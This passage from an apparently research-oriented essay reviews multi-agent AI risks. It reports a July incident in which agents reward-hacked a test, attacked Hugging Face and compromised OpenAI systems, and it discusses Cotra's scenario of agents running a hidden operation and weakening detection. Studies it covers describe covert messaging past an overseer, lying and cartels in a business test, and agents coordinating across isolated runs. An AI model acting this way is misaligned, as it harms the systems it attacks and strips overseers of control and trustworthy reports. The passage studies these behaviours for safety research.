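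In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose non-profit campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares the agents to bees and suggests that a swarm may be better viewed as a single mind. The idea has some support, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one model and the agents often understood one another's cryptic messages with hardly any context. But they also overwrote each other's work, suspected each other of malice and disagreed about what was acceptable, so although sharing a model made them think alike, they were not a single decision-maker.

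Sceptics think the social language obscures a simpler cause. One Useful Thing says the agents' common goal was to get a good score on ExploitGym. War on the Rocks reports that OpenAI describes much of the behaviour as "reward hacking", meaning they pursued the score by unintended means, and warns against attributing loyalty or fear of death to the agents. On this view, impossible tests pushed the agents towards cheating, and communication made the cheating more effective.

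This explains why the agents joined the attack better than tribalism does, and the motive counts support it. It explains less well why agents with plenty of budget left would sacrifice their own chances. War on the Rocks itself warns against complacency, because agents can be deceptive and dangerous as a group without wanting to rebel. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous even though they only wanted to pass an exam.

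Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating researchers had known about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The combination of scale, cooperation, ambition and deception worried her. She expects that within about six months, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. These agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. They could eventually gain control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI.

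"More than halfway" is a judgement, since nobody knows how far there is to go. The agents had many of the skills that Cotra's scenario requires, including delegation, recruitment and passing projects to successors, but they did not clearly have a goal that would outlast the test. Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could give agents a reason to maintain a hidden operation, while the sceptical account implies that removing impossible tests would remove much of the motive.

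The agents' behaviour after 13 July might help to settle this, but the investigation did not cover those days. OpenAI reports that agents went on to compromise more of its own systems when Hugging Face was already closed to them. The sceptical account would gain support if they were still looking for ways to pass ExploitGym, whereas Cotra's warning would look much stronger if they had started to pursue access for its own sake.

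## Comparisons that show which conditions change the outcome

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, such as six copies of a model that all pick the same bug to fix. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. It covers any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, so an overfished lake counts as well as a fight. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents communicate better, but warn that greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse.

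They also list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | What it means | Main evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Experiments |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group | Experiments on how errors spread |
| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour harmful traits | Simulations over several generations |
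| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Simple learning agents and a stock market crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or make threats they can't take back | Mostly theory |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Some evidence on abilities, little on goals |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new ways to attack or be attacked | Experiments and real attacks |

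Several of these factors were present in the July incident, along with impossible tests and training in collaboration. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for those tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests. Because so many conditions were present at once, nobody can tell from the incident alone which of them mattered. To find out, researchers need a comparison that changes one condition and keeps the rest the same.

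Hammond and colleagues ran one such test on driving. They trained one GPT-3.5 model on American conventions, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they move left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The gap is too large to be due to chance. However, two models trained on the same country's rules would be a better control, because the extra training might have made the models worse drivers in other ways.

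In another test, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining facts each time. An assignment passed from agent to agent might lose details in the same way, leaving the last agent with a goal that nobody chose. But an agent passing on an assignment has more reason to preserve the details than one rewriting an article to be funny.

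According to a study cited by Hammond and colleagues, German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms raised their margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. This comparison is better evidence than a single incident but weaker than an experiment, because the stations chose whether to adopt the software.

### Central, decentralised and self-chosen structures

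Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their answers together. In central groups, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it over several rounds. Decentralised groups debated until they agreed, and hybrid groups combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion. The researchers used nine models and gave each arrangement the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. The results for three of their six sets of tasks show the change in success rate relative to a single agent:

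| Task | Independent | Central | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% | +73% |
| Office work | −11% | −1% | +6% | −1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −50% | −42% | −39% |

The type of task mattered much more than whether the group had a central coordinator. Financial analysis has parts that agents can research at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials into place and build it. A group with a central coordinator had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third build the wall, although only the building was necessary.

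*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by varying how much an orchestrator left for other agents to decide. Changing this had modest effects on how the groups organised themselves, but the type of task and what agents retained from earlier work mattered more.

A central orchestrator may still help contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. Groups got tasks wrong only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

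In Dochkina's experiments with Claude, agents that worked in a fixed order and chose their own roles did better than agents with a coordinator. With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, they also did better, by about 12% in groups of 16. In the pilot with eight agents, the scores were 0.724 for the fixed order, 0.640 for the coordinator and 0.503 when all the agents chose at once. Dochkina's coordinator assigned roles once and never checked the results, whereas the orchestrator that Kim and colleagues used could correct the other agents as they worked. "Central" therefore means different things in the two studies, and checking the agents' work may matter more than giving orders.

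These are mostly measures of how well a group works. Dochkina also measured hierarchy, using the longest chain of agents that depended on one another's work. In groups of 32 or 64, the average length of this chain was 1.22 for the simplest tasks and 1.56 for the hardest, in which different parties had conflicting interests. It did not rise steadily with difficulty, since the second-easiest tasks had the lowest average, 1.06. A longer chain also doesn't necessarily mean a stronger social hierarchy, because an agent can use another's work without deferring to its judgement.

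Memory may matter more than task difficulty in creating lasting positions. When Dochkina's agents chose their roles afresh for each task, they did not settle into fixed ones. In another series, agents had skill profiles that developed with experience, and they specialised more consistently. This fits the theory that ranks need some record of the past, but the two series also differed in how the system assigned work.

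Dochkina also tested how much a group depends on its best-connected agent. After she removed that agent from a group of 32, the quality of the work recovered within one round, just as it did when she removed an agent at random. There was no such comparison in the July incident. Her result suggests that a group may easily survive losing its best-connected agent. But her tasks were artificial, and a coordinator that has the only copy of a long project's plans would be harder to replace.

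### Identical and mixed models

Copies of a model often behave alike. In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and all the Llama agents belonged to the same cooperative type. The study also varied whether agents had to extract enough of a resource to stay solvent. None of the 540 agents took the maximum throughout, not even the 141 that could stay solvent only by taking a lot and would have harmed nobody by doing so. Between 22% and 32% of the agents that could go insolvent did.

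This is evidence that language-model agents don't always start hoarding when their survival is at stake. The agents may have learned restraint in training or misjudged how much they needed. But taking more did no harm to others, so the experiment can't show what the agents would do if they had to choose between their own survival and another agent's.

The choice of model has a clearer effect. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude groups cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini groups were often below 60%. Because every group went through selection, these differences show the effect of the model, not of selection. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*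 (2026) also found marked differences between model families in a social dilemma played on a network. Even related versions of a model behaved differently as a group after changes to their alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as people intend.

There is much less evidence on what happens when models are mixed. El Kandoussi found that mixed groups developed more distinct roles than groups of copies of one model. The mixed town in *Emergence World* adds little, because its roles differed as well as its models.

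Mixing altruistic and selfish agents can help or hurt a group, depending on how quickly its shared resource grows back. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) prompted language-model agents to be altruistic or selfish and had them share a resource. Altruistic groups lasted longer than selfish or half-and-half groups when the resource grew back slowly, but half-and-half groups did better when it grew back quickly. Simpler simulations in the same study suggest that mixed groups adapt faster because they start with more variety.

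Copies of a model might also collude more easily, because each can predict the others. Suppose two copies play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q, its expected score is 3q if it cooperates and 5 − 4q if it defects. By this reasoning, it should cooperate when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Some philosophers reject the argument because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. But agents that reason this way could cooperate without exchanging messages, which would be useful on a shared project and harmful in a market.

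Shared knowledge also helps agents hide messages. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model had to send another a secret message while an equally capable overseer monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded in 26% of attempts and GPT-3.5 in 18%. Success rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

Anderson recommends using a monitor from a different model family, because a copy of the agents' model might fail in the same way they do. But a monitor from another family may lack the background it needs to spot a hidden message.

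### Joint and competing rewards

Developers can reward an agent for its own results, for the group's results or for beating the others. The Hawk–Dove game, with a prize of 2 and an injury of 6, shows how much this could matter:

| What each agent maximises | Best reply to Hawk | Best reply to Dove | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Dove | Hawk | One agent yields |
| Both payoffs combined | Dove | Either | No fights |
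| Its own payoff minus the other's | Hawk | Hawk | Constant fighting |

With relative rewards, an agent that yields to a Hawk ends up 2 points behind. If it fights, both agents lose the same amount on average, so neither falls behind. Agents would therefore have no reason to yield, and both the dominance hierarchy and the peace would disappear.

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues described several questions as "largely unanswered", including whether training on relative rewards makes language models more prone to conflict. There is more evidence from simpler agents that learn by trial and error. Penalizing them for unequal outcomes has improved cooperation in sequential social dilemmas. Hammond and colleagues also cite work in which agents cooperated more when they gave more weight to future rewards, although Leibo and colleagues found that such agents attacked more in the game Gathering. Giving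 future rewards more weight probably encourages whichever strategy brings more reward later.

Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed two kinds of training, one specific to business and one designed to make Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8. This is suggestive, but because Anthropic removed both at once, we can't tell which was responsible or whether competing rewards were the problem. The cartels also show that training agents to handle rivals can lead to collusion as well as conflict.

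### Training agents to work together

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will increasingly train agents in groups. Several agents can try different approaches to a hard problem or split up a long one. Anthropic's research tool, which uses several copies of Claude, outperformed a single copy by 90.2% on the company's own test and cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. For now, developers often specify each agent's role in a prompt. Epoch AI expects training to make these prompts unnecessary, as it did for "let's think step by step", an instruction once used to get models to reason. Agents that have learned to cooperate could decide how many helpers to start and how to divide the work.

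The research tool used 3.75 times as much text as a single agent, which is one obstacle to using groups. Another is that some tasks don't divide well. Epoch AI thinks most economically important tasks do divide well, but results from Kim and colleagues are a reason for caution. When they gave groups and single agents the same amount of computing, groups did much better on financial analysis and much worse on planning.

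Joint training should make agents better at avoiding duplicate work and sharing what they learn, but the same skills could help them collude. An agent that has learned to take assignments from an orchestrator may also take them from a peer that starts giving orders. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this kind of training played an important role in making its agents defer to one another in July. If so, joint training is a cause of coordination hierarchies, but OpenAI's belief is weaker evidence than a comparison with agents that lacked the training.

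Anderson reports another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. If Anthropic had not trained its models jointly, joint training could not be the only cause of such behaviour. But Anderson thinks the company probably does something similar, so the incident is inconclusive. A developer could test the effect of joint training by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they practised working with other agents, then giving both the same tests in supposed isolation.

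How developers divide the reward within a group may also matter. If they give more to the agents that seem to contribute most, Anderson expects agents to exaggerate their own work and hide it from other agents who might claim the credit. If developers reward a group for finishing quickly, agents might shorten their messages until people can no longer follow them.

### Rules, sanctions and the shared environment

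Enforceable rules can help people share a resource. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) cites experiments in which people preserved a common resource much better when they could punish one another.

The evidence from AI agents is narrower. Sanctions helped the berry-eating agents in Köster and colleagues' experiment and lowered prices in Garra's market, but neither experiment measured rank. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for letting agents reward or penalise one another had yet to transfer from simple learning agents to language models.

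Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that safety depends on such rules as well as on each model. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten keep fishing and come home with a full catch, so more captains will be tempted to ignore the next warning. Well-behaved AI agents could similarly lose out to less scrupulous ones. Bariach and Law still consider training safe models essential, but they want developers to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact.

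A fine would change the captains' calculation only if it were large and likely enough. If a catch is worth 10 and the fine is 50, a captain profits on average from ignoring the warning when the chance of a fine is below 20%. Fines are harder to apply to AI agents because a fine or a bad reputation does little to deter an owner who can easily delete an agent and create another. The system would first have to link each agent to someone who can be held responsible.

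There is some evidence that individuals who behave well can still behave badly as a group. Anderson describes an espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude to split their work into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. He also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. The influence of Moltbook's instruction files also suggests that the environment affects how agents behave.

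However, a group may behave badly only because its agents were already misbehaving. Anderson points out that the OpenAI agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The towns in *Emergence World* had the same rules but very different amounts of crime, which shows how much the model matters. Anthropic appears to have stopped Claude from forming cartels by changing its training rather than the market.

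The fishing analogy also depends on agents copying whatever succeeds. Captains can learn from the boats that ignored the warning, but a language model usually doesn't learn from its neighbours' success once it is in use. The pressure would have to come from owners and developers, as in Hendrycks's argument about selection, and they could resist it. Better rules aren't always safe either. Anderson warns that agents may learn to hide bad behaviour if training rewards them for results while a monitor penalises that behaviour.

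These objections are good reasons to keep working on individual models, but they don't show that the environment is unimportant. To compare the two, researchers could test several models under several sets of rules, repeat each combination many times, and measure how much of the difference in behaviour comes from the model and how much from the rules.

### Conditions and their effects

The table lists both comparisons from the earlier experiments and conditions that were only present when something happened. A result from one kind of agent may not apply to another.

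| Condition | Effect on hierarchy, conflict or unassigned goals | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can recognise one another | Stronger dominance hierarchies | Strong for simple learning agents that play Chicken |
| Scarce resources | More attacks | Good for simple learning agents; language-model agents that risked insolvency did not hoard |
| Assigned rank | More deference by the lower-ranked agent | Moderate, from one experiment with older models |
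| Elected leader | Less overfishing | Moderate, because the agents' personalities also differed |
| Central or decentralised structure | Changes how well groups work; little known about emergent rank | Good for performance, weak for rank |
| Larger group | Makes conventions more predictable or harder to reach, depending on what each agent sees | Good for simple choices, weak for rank and conflict |
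| Memory or shared records | Help roles, ranks and goal drift to last | Moderate, from theory and a few comparisons |
| Different model | Large differences in cooperation and conflict | Strong that models differ, weaker on why |
| Mixed models | More distinct roles; unclear effect on conflict | Weak to moderate |
| Incompatible instructions | Sabotage | Moderate, because Anthropic reported no comparison with compatible instructions |
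| Relative or competing rewards | More conflict in theory, and possibly collusion | Weak for language models |
| Sanctions or monitoring | Less rule-breaking and lower prices | Moderate in narrow settings, weak for rank |
| Joint training | Possibly more deference and unwanted cooperation | Weak, because it was only present in the July incident |
| Impossible tasks | Possibly more cheating and requests for help from other agents | Weak, because they were only present in the July incident |
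| Threat to another model | Models often protect it, which might reflect an unassigned goal | Good that it happens, weak on why |
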